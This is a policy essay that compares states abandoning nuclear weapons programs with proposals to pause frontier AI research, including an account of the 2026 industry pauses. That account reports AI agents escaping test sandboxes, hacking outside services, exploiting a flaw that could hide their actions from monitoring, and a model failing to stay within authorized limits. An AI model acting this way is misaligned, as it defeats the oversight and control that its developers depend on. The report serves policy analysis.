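Central control lets a government halt a weapons program once someone in charge wants to, but it does not cause the government to stop, since India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all built their weapons in state programs. After China's first nuclear test in 1964, Homi Bhabha, the head of India's Atomic Energy Commission, lobbied for a bomb. He claimed that 50 bombs would cost less than $21 million, a figure that left out the reactors and the plants for separating plutonium. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri opposed building weapons but let the commission prepare for a "peaceful" explosion. Bhabha's successor, Vikram Sarabhai, ordered that work to stop, but the halt was easily undone.

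Sarabhai, who had been able to halt the work on his own, died in 1971. Scientists who favoured the bomb then lobbied Prime Minister Indira Gandhi, and a small group restarted the work. India carried out its explosion in 1974. Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, reports that the defence minister learned of the final decision only ten days before the explosion, and that nobody had asked the armed forces how the weapon would affect their plans.

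A change of regime can help because a new government has less reason to defend its predecessors' projects. Argentina and Brazil partly fit this pattern, although their cooperation began under military rule. However, some new regimes keep weapons programs. France replaced the Fourth Republic with the Fifth in 1958 and tested its first bomb in 1960. Pakistan returned to civilian rule in 1988, and an elected government carried out the country's first nuclear tests ten years later. South Africa's cabinet approved dismantling its weapons before the regime changed.

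Three of the four countries stopped without a security guarantee, and France built a bomb although it belonged to NATO, so a guarantee was neither necessary nor sufficient. But these four countries probably make guarantees look less important than they were because, unlike West Germany and Japan, none of them had a nuclear ally clearly committed to its defence. Robichaud gives guarantees much more weight in his account of the period after India's test, when the United States reassured allies in Europe and Asia that were willing to forgo nuclear weapons.

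India, like Sweden, was non-aligned, so its officials rejected the idea of guarantees from individual nuclear powers. They also publicly doubted that any guarantee would be credible. Swedish officers found it easier to count on American help because their government never had to accept it openly.

The Koreas show that a regional bargain can fail. A joint declaration by North and South Korea, in force from 1992, banned nuclear weapons, enrichment and reprocessing on the peninsula and provided for mutual inspections. The two governments never agreed on how to carry out the inspections, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. They had not signed a peace treaty, whereas Argentina and Brazil had settled their main dispute, and their engineers had visited some of each other's plants, years before the two countries created ABACC.

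A bargain between two rivals also works less well if one of them fears someone else. India had lost a war to China in 1962, so a promise from Pakistan alone would not have removed India's reasons for wanting a bomb. Argentina had a similar problem after 1982, when it lost a war to Britain, a nuclear power. Its elected leaders still opened their nuclear plants to Brazil, which suggests they did not think a bomb would help them against Britain.

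A reduced threat made dismantling easier to defend in South Africa. But Israel kept its weapons after making peace with Egypt in 1979, and Britain and France kept theirs after the Soviet Union collapsed. None of the five conditions was sufficient, and only state control was even arguably necessary. Countries that met more of the conditions also did not always give up more. South Africa gave up the most, although it met fewer conditions than Argentina.

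### What the main theories explain

Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, compares three explanations for why states build or give up nuclear weapons. In the *security model*, a threatened state builds a bomb or relies on an ally that has one, and can give up its own weapons when the threat fades. De Klerk's public account of South Africa's decision fits this model well.

But Sagan warns that the evidence for this model is often weak. It depends on statements by leaders, who want to show that they acted in the national interest, and on threats that rose or fell at about the right time. A historian who already knows that a country stopped can usually find some threat that had eased. Supporters of the model say that Argentina and Brazil had no reason to arm against each other because they had not fought since 1828, but that was also true in the late 1970s, when both were starting secret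 enrichment projects.

Sweden's decision is also hard to explain with the security model. Sagan points out that several European countries within reach of Soviet forces, including Sweden, Switzerland and West Germany, did not build their own bomb, while France did. *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation* defends the model by arguing that security concerns also underlie domestic politics and norms. This is partly true of Sweden, where opponents argued that a bomb would invite attack. But if a constant Soviet threat can explain both the wish for a bomb and the decision not to build one, something else must explain why Swedes changed their minds.

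In Sagan's *domestic politics model*, nuclear scientists, parts of the armed forces and politicians may want a bomb for their own purposes, and a program ends when they lose influence. The model fits Sweden well, because the army and navy feared for their budgets and Erlander was trying to hold his party together. It also fits Brazil, where the navy wanted a submarine and won the struggle for money.

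Sagan thinks the South African government gave up its nuclear weapons because it feared leaving them to the African National Congress (ANC). As evidence, he notes that it burned policy documents and dismantled the bombs before inspectors arrived. Both actions fit his explanation but could have had other reasons, and Möser's later archival research found no direct evidence for it. Sagan acknowledges a larger weakness in the domestic model. Nobody has worked out when a coalition for the bomb will form or win, so the model is better at explaining decisions afterwards than at predicting them.

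In the *norms model*, governments also care about what nuclear weapons symbolize about their country. Sagan argues that a nuclear test brought prestige in the 1960s, but that by the 1990s membership of the NPT was a better way to gain respect. South Africa's foreign ministry made much the same argument in its 1988 memorandum. Sweden also fits the model well, although its public had turned against the bomb before the NPT existed, so the treaty cannot have caused that change. Argentina and Brazil fit less well, because they renounced nuclear explosives while still refusing to join the treaty, which they considered unfair.

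Etel Solingen's *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint* (1994) gives a more specific domestic explanation. As Sagan summarizes it, banks, exporters and finance officials wanted access to world markets and opposed expensive nuclear projects that hindered it. When governments came to depend on these groups' support, the projects lost protection. This explains the agreements that Menem and Collor signed in 1990 and 1991 well, but not the one between the generals in 1980. It also helps explain why South Africa wanted to escape its isolation. Sweden had an open, exporting economy both when it was preparing a bomb and when it stopped, so openness cannot explain the change. India began opening its economy in 1991 but still tested more weapons in 1998.

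Jacques Hymans focuses on individual leaders in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006). He argues that those most likely to order a bomb are "oppositional nationalists", who see their country as locked in conflict with an enemy and as at least that enemy's equal. They feel both fear and pride. In his view, Argentina's leaders had the pride but saw Brazil more as a competitor than as an enemy. They wanted an independent nuclear industry and resisted foreign controls, but did not want a bomb. His account fits Castro Madero's 1976 offer of a joint declaration with Brazil, but not General Galtieri's secret design group.

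Hymans's approach also helps explain why South Africa's policy changed when de Klerk succeeded P. W. Botha. It is less useful for Sweden, where Erlander first leaned toward the bomb and later turned against it. Hymans treats a leader's idea of the nation as fairly stable, so that idea cannot easily explain why one leader changed his mind.

In *Never Say Never Again*, Ariel Levite (2002) questions whether many of these governments had decided anything. He describes nuclear hedging, in which a state keeps the option of building a bomb without committing to it. Sweden's policy of "freedom of action" is a clear example, and Argentina and Brazil did something similar. Müller and Schmidt say hedging suits politicians because they can tell opponents of the bomb that they have not chosen it and supporters that they have not ruled it out. South Africa went well beyond hedging when it built weapons.

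Levite gives the United States most of the credit for the small number of nuclear powers, because it created a political climate that discouraged new programs. The Swedish case supports this argument best, since cheap American uranium undermined the reactors meant to supply Sweden's plutonium. In Argentina and Brazil, American pressure helped mainly by uniting the two governments against it, which Washington had not intended. Levite (2019) also warns that research on reversals depends on good primary records. This is a serious problem for studying South Africa and Brazil, where many of the files are gone.

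Kutchesfahani (2012, *Nuclear Engineering International*) argues that experts also played a role in Argentina and Brazil. Scientists and diplomats from the two countries first came together over their shared hostility to the non-proliferation system, and later designed the inspections that their presidents adopted. This account better explains how the governments had a workable plan ready in 1990 than why they wanted one.

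Müller and Schmidt make the boldest general claim, that democracy, or a move toward it, is enough to keep a country from acquiring nuclear weapons once the NPT is in force. They make an exception for countries whose weapons programs were already well established when the treaty took effect. They give democracy and the treaty together more weight than alliances, technology or economic liberalization. Argentina and Brazil fit the claim about democracy, but both stayed outside the NPT for years after military rule ended. South Africa was moving toward democracy when it dismantled its bombs, but a minority government made the decision. Sweden was a democracy throughout and had largely lost interest in nuclear weapons before the treaty took effect.

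The exception for established programs lets the theory fit India and Israel, which are democracies with nuclear weapons. But it is hard to judge how well established a program was without looking at whether it survived. South Africa's program had six finished bombs and a loyal staff, and it still ended quickly.

The theories tend not to emphasize that leaders came to doubt the bomb would do what they wanted. Erlander and South Africa's foreign ministry both came to see the bomb as more likely to endanger their country than to protect it. The evidence for Argentina and Brazil is thinner, but each could expect the other to match any bomb it built. Such doubts only partly explain the decisions, because we still need to know why they prevailed when they did. In Sweden they could spread during a decade of public debate, while in South Africa they had little effect until a new president shared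 them.

### Ukraine and Libya

Later events have made giving up nuclear weapons look riskier. Ukraine had more than 4,000 Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory when it became independent in 1991. In polls cited by Sagan, support for keeping an arsenal rose from 18% in May 1992 to as much as 45% in the summer of 1993. Parliament still voted to join the NPT in November 1994, and the last weapons left in 1996. Russia promised in the 1994 Budapest Memorandum to respect Ukraine's borders, then seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Some observers now think Ukraine was naive, as the German research institute SWP notes in *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!* (2026). Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, gave up his weapons program in 2003. In 2011 NATO aircraft bombed his forces during an uprising, and rebels killed him. The French research institute Ifri (2024) lists both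 countries, along with Iran and Iraq, as reasons other governments trust the United States less in non-proliferation bargains.

Neither Ukraine nor Libya gave up a working deterrent. Moscow controlled the launch codes for Ukraine's missiles, and Libya was still far from having a bomb. But other leaders can see what happened to both, and *Non-Proliferation in an Age of Nuclear Weapons* reports that politicians in countries including South Korea, Poland and Ukraine have suggested that nuclear weapons could make their countries safer. SWP adds that no American ally is known to have decided to build them. The two cases do the most damage to bargains in which a country disarms in return for a stronger power's promise. South Africa dismantled its bombs without such a promise, and Argentina and Brazil can check each other's nuclear plants without depending on Washington.

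### What the four countries kept

All four countries gave up nuclear explosives but continued to develop their civil nuclear research and industry, which the NPT allows. Sweden built a fleet of light-water power reactors. South Africa used its bomb material to make medical isotopes, and Argentina and Brazil kept their power stations and enrichment plants.

Keeping the civil nuclear industry probably made each decision easier. Many scientists and engineers could continue their careers, and governments did not have to write off everything they had spent. Brazil's navy could give up any claim to a bomb and still build its submarine reactor. Sagan recommends doing this deliberately, by offering weapons scientists other research that brings money and prestige.

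It also helped that inspectors could check the boundary between civil and military use by measuring uranium and plutonium. Governments found it much harder to keep to a boundary between permitted and banned research, as in Sweden's ban of 1958. Joy's relinquishment can include giving up the pursuit of knowledge itself, which none of these governments tried to do with nuclear physics. A general halt to AI research would therefore go further than anything the four countries did.

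## Who could order AI research to stop

The best-known proposal to give up whole fields of research came from Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, in his April 2000 *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics (including intelligent machines). Their products could copy themselves, so one accident or attack might spread in a way that a bomb cannot. He considered building defences against them and moving people into space, but rejected both. He proposed relinquishment instead, which meant limiting development of the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

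### Joy's precedents and Kurzweil's reply

Joy's main precedent was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons, alone and without conditions. These weapons would have taken great effort to develop, but other states or terrorists could then have copied them easily, so the country was safer without them. Joy saw the 1972 and 1993 conventions against biological and chemical weapons as the same choice in treaty form. He also recalled the Acheson-Lilienthal report of 1946, which proposed that states hand nuclear weapons work to an international agency. It led to the Baruch Plan, which the United Nations never adopted. He did not mention Sweden, South Africa, Argentina or Brazil.

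The precedents he cited were narrower than his proposal. The United States stopped developing biological weapons in its own laboratories but continued other biological research. The treaty that followed did not stop the Soviet Union, which signed it and then secretly expanded its germ-weapons program.

Joy saw that commerce would make his proposal harder to carry out, because companies were developing the new technologies for profit, whereas governments had developed nuclear, biological and chemical weapons largely in their own laboratories. Yet he never said who would order a halt. He wrote about what people might agree on "as a species", and hoped scientists would adopt something like the Hippocratic oath and speak out when others broke it.

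Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, replied in October with *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He agreed that the dangers were real but thought it impossible to give up broad fields of technology. He wrote that nanotechnology was "far from a single, centralized effort", because many projects with different goals were making things smaller. Giving up technological progress, he argued, would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations". It would also deprive sick people of treatments and drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would continue it.

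Kurzweil did accept what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. His example was a guideline proposed by the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization, under which researchers would not build physical devices that could copy themselves in the natural environment. Researchers could continue all other work in nanotechnology.

*Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, a reply to Joy by the philosopher Max More, was harsher and called relinquishment "a utopian fantasy". More asked how anyone could stop every company, government and hidden group in the world when nobody had stopped nuclear weapons from spreading. His comparison is weak, because most of the countries that considered building the bomb never did. But those governments were deciding about their own programs, so their record is little evidence of whether anyone could stop companies or hidden groups.

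### Few places to train a model, many places to run one

Joy expected the new technologies to require only knowledge, not "large facilities or rare raw materials". This has not been true of frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Companies train them in huge data centres on specialized chips, most of which Nvidia designs. Nvidia reported $89 billion in data-centre revenue for the quarter to July 2026. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest a combined total of about $725 billion in 2026, according to a count in Tom's Hardware. In September the research organization Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation. Its capacity of about 946 megawatts is roughly the output of one of Koeberg's two reactors.

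A government that wanted to halt the largest training runs would therefore have to deal with fairly few sites and suppliers. Since 2022, the United States has used this bottleneck for another purpose, to restrict exports of the most advanced AI chips to China.

Joy's forecast was much more accurate for models that companies have already trained. He wrote that ideas, unlike uranium or plutonium, need no mining or refining and that people can copy them freely. Anyone can likewise download, copy and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and its publisher cannot recall the copies. According to Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, models that fit on consumer graphics cards match the performance of frontier models within a year.

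Other companies also catch up quickly. Epoch combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 when it came out in August 2025, the highest score at the time. By late May 2026, at least six companies had a model that scored 150 or higher: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese companies Alibaba and Moonshot. Moonshot had published its model's weights.

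In each of these companies, executives decide what to train and answer to a board and investors. That is about as centralized as South Africa's bomb program, and an order to stop can take effect within days. But no one has authority over all the companies. Brazil's president struggled to control nuclear projects split among three armed services, although he was their commander-in-chief. AI has more independent decision-makers than Brazil's projects did, in several countries, and some have already given their models away.

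### How much time one company's halt would buy

Suppose the leading company stops work on a model that would have had some dangerous new capability. The world gets that capability when the company resumes or when a competitor catches up, whichever happens first. If H is the length of the halt and G is the competitor's gap, the delay D is the smaller of the two:

D = min(H, G)

If a company with a three-month lead halts for six weeks, it delays the capability by six weeks. Even if it halts permanently, the delay is only three months.

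Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave rough figures for these gaps in an essay of 30 November 2026, which *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes. He wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He was arguing that Anthropic's six-week delay was a serious sacrifice, so he had a reason to make the gaps sound small.

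In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. Epoch measured the lag for each day by taking the best open model and finding the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better.

This test is generous because an open model counts as level if it is ahead in at least 5% of the statistical comparisons. When Epoch required a higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

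| Who stops permanently | Who gets there next | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One leading American company | Another American company | Rarely more than a few months |
| All American frontier companies | A Chinese company | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months |
| All companies with closed models | A publisher of open-weight models | 4 to 6 months on average |

The first two rows use Amodei's figures and the third uses Epoch's. The last two rows overlap because several leading open-weight models are Chinese.

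The true lag of open models is probably longer than four months. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, and that leading companies do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap may be almost twice as large as public tests suggest. It also warned that outside services sometimes run open models badly, which would make the gap look larger than it is. The lag varies by skill, and in October Epoch put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

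All these estimates describe the lag while the leading companies continue their research. If the leaders stopped, competitors would no longer have newer models' answers to train on or new publications to learn from, so the delay would be longer than the present lag. But competitors might also hire researchers from the company that had stopped, or raise more money because they could now take the lead. Nobody has measured which effect would be larger.

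Competitors would also need enough chips to take the next step. Catching up seems to take much less computation than leading. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about one-eleventh of the computation used for GPT-5, and the model scored only about two points lower. The GPT-5 figure is speculative, and it is unclear whether a competitor could use so little computation without a leader to follow.

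The calculation also depends on no one stealing the halted model. A thief with a copy of the weights would not have to catch up, so a company that has already trained a dangerous model must both stop work and guard the model. If the halt covers only training, the company's researchers can keep improving their methods and make up some of the lost time once the halt ends.

### The pauses of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic released a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The reason for such a condition, as the calculation above shows, is that a company with a small lead gains little time by stopping alone and may lose its position. Even so, Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some of their work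 later that year.

| Start, 2026 | Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use internet tools | Resumed case by case |
| Summer | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, but longer for the largest run |
| Summer | Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the training |
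| 20 September | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days |
| September | OpenAI | Planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

The companies ordered all these halts themselves. OpenAI's summer pauses came after its models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's models also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In August OpenAI wrote that it had immediately paused research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, then decided case by case which could safely resume.

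OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company had early evidence that its coming model, GPT-6 Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk in its own safety framework. Smaller training runs continued. OpenAI held back the largest planned run until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. In another September post, OpenAI presented the pause as proof that it would slow or stop work it could not make safe, but added that the pause "did not halt all research".

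Anthropic's summer halt was similar. In its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments.

OpenAI stopped again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's finding that unknown software flaws allowed agents to "escape sandboxes, move between systems, and reach the live internet". OpenAI fixed the flaws, restricted internet access and resumed training on 1 October.

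Before that review, OpenAI's managers could have ordered a halt, but they could not have been sure that their own systwould comply. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, had found a related flaw earlier in the year, which agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

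OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Reuters. OpenAI withheld a finished product but did not stop research. It has since released other powerful models, including GPT-6 Cyber in early November, which it rated "Critical" for cyber risk.

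Anthropic's pause in November was different because no incident had prompted it. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei had called for the industry to slow down. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. In a second part on 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, for its next model. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that pretraining would start in January at the earliest.

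UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. He acknowledged that smaller-scale research was continuing and would offset part of the delay.

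He also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to investors and competition. UNN also reports that Anthropic had recently suspended the public release of new frontier models.

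OpenAI published its own statement a few hours after Amodei's essay. It proposed a limit on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, which developers could raise as safety techniques improve. Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), a Chinese report on both statements, reports that OpenAI said its September pause had put it at a real disadvantage against competitors.

All the training pauses with a known or planned length are much shorter than the four-month lag of open models. Anthropic's delay should therefore hold back a new capability by at most six weeks, unless the company extends it, and probably by less because some research continues. But the companies used the time to fix security flaws, and those fixes could last much longer than the pauses.

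Amodei's plan to review progress in January resembles Erlander's policy of postponing a decision and setting a date to revisit it. Sweden could wait ten years because nobody was competing with it to build a Swedish bomb, but Anthropic's competitors can use every week that it waits.

### Would new leaders stop?

South Africa's de Klerk ended a program that his predecessor had built, and civilian presidents in Argentina and Brazil opened plants that generals had kept secret. The AI pauses of 2026, however, happened under the executives who had built the companies, so a short halt does not require a change of leadership. A long halt would be harder for any chief executive, including a new one, because it would threaten the business.

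Investors are one reason. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the most ever for a first listing. Amodei announced the training delay 11 days later, when the shares had already dipped below their initial price of $83. Shareholders may tolerate six weeks spent on security, but they invested in a company that sells access to ever better models and would probably object to a halt with no end date.

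Employees can also resist. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within a week. This was not a direct test, because the board had not announced a halt to research, but a board that ordered a halt would also risk losing its researchers to a competitor. Anthropic began in 2021, when Amodei and others left OpenAI. South Africa's bomb designers could not take their work to another employer in the country.

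A new leader also has to want to stop. Joy pointed out that the scientists at Los Alamos kept working on the atomic bomb after Germany's defeat, although they had started because they feared a German bomb. He thought the project had built up too much momentum. An AI company could likewise keep going after its leaders had come to doubt that the race was worth winning.

A new government could do more than a new chief executive, because it could make laws that apply to every company in its territory.

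### Legal powers to stop a model

The European Union already has some of this power. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers apply to models on the European market. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on sale or into use, so the Commission could keep a finished model from European customers but could not use these powers to forbid the research behind it. A company could also keep training a model in the United States and not offer it in Europe. If a company had published a model's weights, a recall could remove them from official download pages but not from computers that already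 had them. China's 2023 rules on generative AI likewise exempt companies and institutes that do not offer their services to the public.

According to UA.News, Amodei wants American law to require companies to assess the risks before each new training run and before using a model internally, as well as before release. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test the models, and a regulator could ban the release of any that proved too dangerous. He argues that voluntary steps are not enough, because only a law can make every company comply. Anthropic would benefit from such a law, since its competitors would have to take on some of the burdens it has already accepted. That is a reason to examine the details closely, but it does not make the argument wrong. A company that pauses alone falls behind its competitors, and a law that applies to everyone reduces that disadvantage.

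An American law could stop research in the country more completely than any chief executive could, but it would not cover companies in China and elsewhere. Amodei estimates that they would usually need no more than 6 to 12 months to catch up. A halt by one company would also leave competitors free to catch up, and they would have a somewhat smaller gap to close.

### Giving up a field or only the largest training runs

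The legal scholar Matthijs Maas thinks people underestimate how often societies hold back from powerful technologies. His examples in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) include nuclear-powered aircraft, weather weapons, radiological "death dust", a Soviet version of the internet and the many nuclear weapons programs that states abandoned. People forget the weapons that states planned but never built. They may also assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked, even when governments dropped it because of risk, treaties or public pressure.

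Some of Maas's cases suggest that governments can discourage a technology without banning it. For centuries, English investors avoided mechanized sawmills because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Maas suggests that governments might similarly redirect investment in computing hardware or change how officials see AI.

His list shows that restraint is possible, but not how likely it is, because it includes only cases in which someone held back and doesn't count the technologies that went ahead despite similar doubts. Several of the halts also covered only one country or agency. The Soviet Union dropped its network, but the United States built the internet. In the early 1990s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ended a ten-year program to develop "machines that think", but other laboratories kept working on AI.

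Maas finds that developers were more likely to hold back when a technology's development was long and uncertain, with no profitable uses along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He judges these conditions weaker or absent for AI. The nuclear cases support him on the first two conditions. Sweden's weapon designers had no product to sell before they had a bomb, while AI companies earn money from each new model and use it to fund the next. This difference is the strongest reason to doubt that the four countries offer a precedent for giving up AI research as a whole.

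Halting only the largest training runs would be a much smaller step. Companies could keep selling their present models and scientists could continue most of their research, much as the four countries gave up nuclear weapons programs but continued other nuclear work. It would also involve far fewer organizations, since few can afford a frontier training run. Kurzweil objected to abandoning broad fields, but this limit is close to the "fine-grained" relinquishment he accepted. Anthropic's 14-day wait is even closer, because it restricts one use of a new model.

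A narrow halt would be difficult because its boundary would not stay in place. Better computer programs do not remove a bomb's need for a certain amount of fissile material, but the computation needed for a given AI capability has been falling as methods improve. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, although the Commission can also designate smaller models. By Epoch's estimates, GPT-5 is well above this threshold, while Kimi K2.5, which scored almost as high, is below it. Companies can also improve a model after pretraining, so a limit on the largest pretraining runs would not have covered the reinforcement learning that OpenAI paused in August.

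Halting the largest training runs could still gain time if every company capable of them took part and regulators lowered the threshold as methods improved. Following the four countries' example would then mean giving up one activity, which is more realistic than giving up all AI research. But the companies that would have to stop are in at least two countries, and no single government can order them all to stop.

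## What guarantees, mutual agreements and inspection could do for AI

A halt that covered both American and Chinese companies would need an agreement between their governments. Each government would want something in return for holding back, and a way to check whether the other was holding back too.

### Trading chips for restraint

A state that gives up a powerful technology may lose protection, income or both, and an ally or supplier can sometimes make up the loss. Sweden got a little help of both kinds from the United States. Swedish officers came to believe that the Americans would help defend the country, and cheap American uranium made other reactors a better source of electricity than the heavy-water type that suited bomb-making.

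The closest AI equivalent to the uranium offer is "Chips for Peace", which the legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe proposed in 2024. He modelled it on Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civil nuclear technology. Member countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and jointly withhold essential inputs, above all advanced chips, from countries that stayed out (summarized in Hatz, 2025, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 studies).

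Uranium fuel for light-water reactors suited this kind of trade because it was good for making electricity and much less useful for making bombs. Advanced chips work equally well for permitted and forbidden purposes. The chips that run a hospital's software can also train a frontier model, so a supplier who sells them in return for a promise of restraint also provides the means to break it.

Renting out computing power would give the supplier more control. The customer would use chips in a data centre abroad, and the supplier could cut off access within minutes if it suspected a forbidden training run. But governments dislike depending on a supplier that can cut them off. Argentina paid far more than it needed to for a German reactor and a Swiss heavy-water plant, partly because it no longer trusted Canada.

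A supplier could also offer finished AI services. A country with no leading AI company might agree not to train frontier models if it got reliable access to the best ones for medicine, science and industry. Many governments could accept this because they are unlikely to lead in AI. China would gain much less, because its companies already have competitive models. Hatz reports that such clubs are often criticized for dividing the world into countries that have the technology and countries that must ask for it, as the NPT did.

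The United States currently treats China more like it treated South Africa in the 1970s than like it treated Sweden. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China can still buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip under licence, but US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it had ordered few because it was trying to develop its own chips.

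None of these measures offers China more chips in return for limits on its AI. They may well slow Chinese companies down, but each restriction also gives China another reason to make its own chips. Once it can, Washington will have less to offer in exchange for those limits.

### Could the United States promise not to use its lead?

If a country halts AI research, the protection it gives up is harder to replace than the income. Sweden could look to a stronger power for protection, but no stronger state can protect China from the United States or the United States from China. The only guarantee available to either is the other's promise not to exploit a lead in AI.

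Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine whether the United States could make such a promise believable. They worry about a rival that expects American AI to give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the lasting ability to get its way against any other country. Even if such an advantage turns out to be impossible, a government that feared for its survival might attack first, at the risk of nuclear war.

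Patell and Guest use "restraint" to mean that the United States would go on developing powerful AI but would not use it to threaten another country's survival. This is not a halt, but it could make one easier for China, because a government that slows its own research needs some assurance about what its rival will do with the lead.

The promise is hard to believe for two reasons. A penalty that would hurt the United States today might matter little once AI had made the country far richer and stronger. American intentions could also change, because voters choose new leaders and power may change the current ones.

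Patell and Guest use a simple game to show which penalties could work. In the game, an aggressive government would gain V by using its advantage against a rival, and its promise makes it lose m. The result depends on when it loses m.

| When the government pays m | Result if it breaks the promise | Result if it keeps the promise | When it keeps the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only if it breaks the promise | V − m | 0 | If m is at least V |
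| In advance, whatever it does later | V − m | −m | Never, if V is above zero |

A sacrifice made in advance to show good faith proves little, because an aggressive government would also make it while waiting to gain an advantage. A penalty for breaking the promise can work, but it has to be at least as large as the gain from breaking it, and the gain from dominating the world could be enormous.

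One of Patell and Guest's more speculative ideas is to place American chips in a country the United States does not control. American companies could use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. The United States might be able to take them back by force, but it would have to strike the host and its rival at the same time. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept this today. They also suggest milder steps, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI models learn to follow, and giving Congress more say over a first strike.

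They conclude that restraint would be very hard to prove to a rival that was certain of both American dominance and American hostility. A rival that was unsure of either would need less reassurance, and several imperfect measures together might be enough. Sweden's case supports this somewhat, since its officers were reassured by a guarantee that nobody is known to have given them. But they were judging a friendly country that already sold them missiles, while Chinese officials would have to judge their main rival.

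### Deterring an AI project with sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) relies on threats instead of promises. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer. They argue that a state that tried to dominate the world with AI could expect its rivals to disable the project first. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

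A rival might spy first, then secretly sabotage training. If that failed, it could launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. "Superintelligence Strategy" argues that the United States and China are already in this situation because large data centres are hard to protect. Burying one would take three to five times as long as building it above ground, and hackers or disloyal staff could still get in.

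They dismiss a voluntary moratorium because, they argue, armed forces want the abilities it would forbid and nobody can check compliance. They also believe states will break treaties that are not backed by the threat of force.

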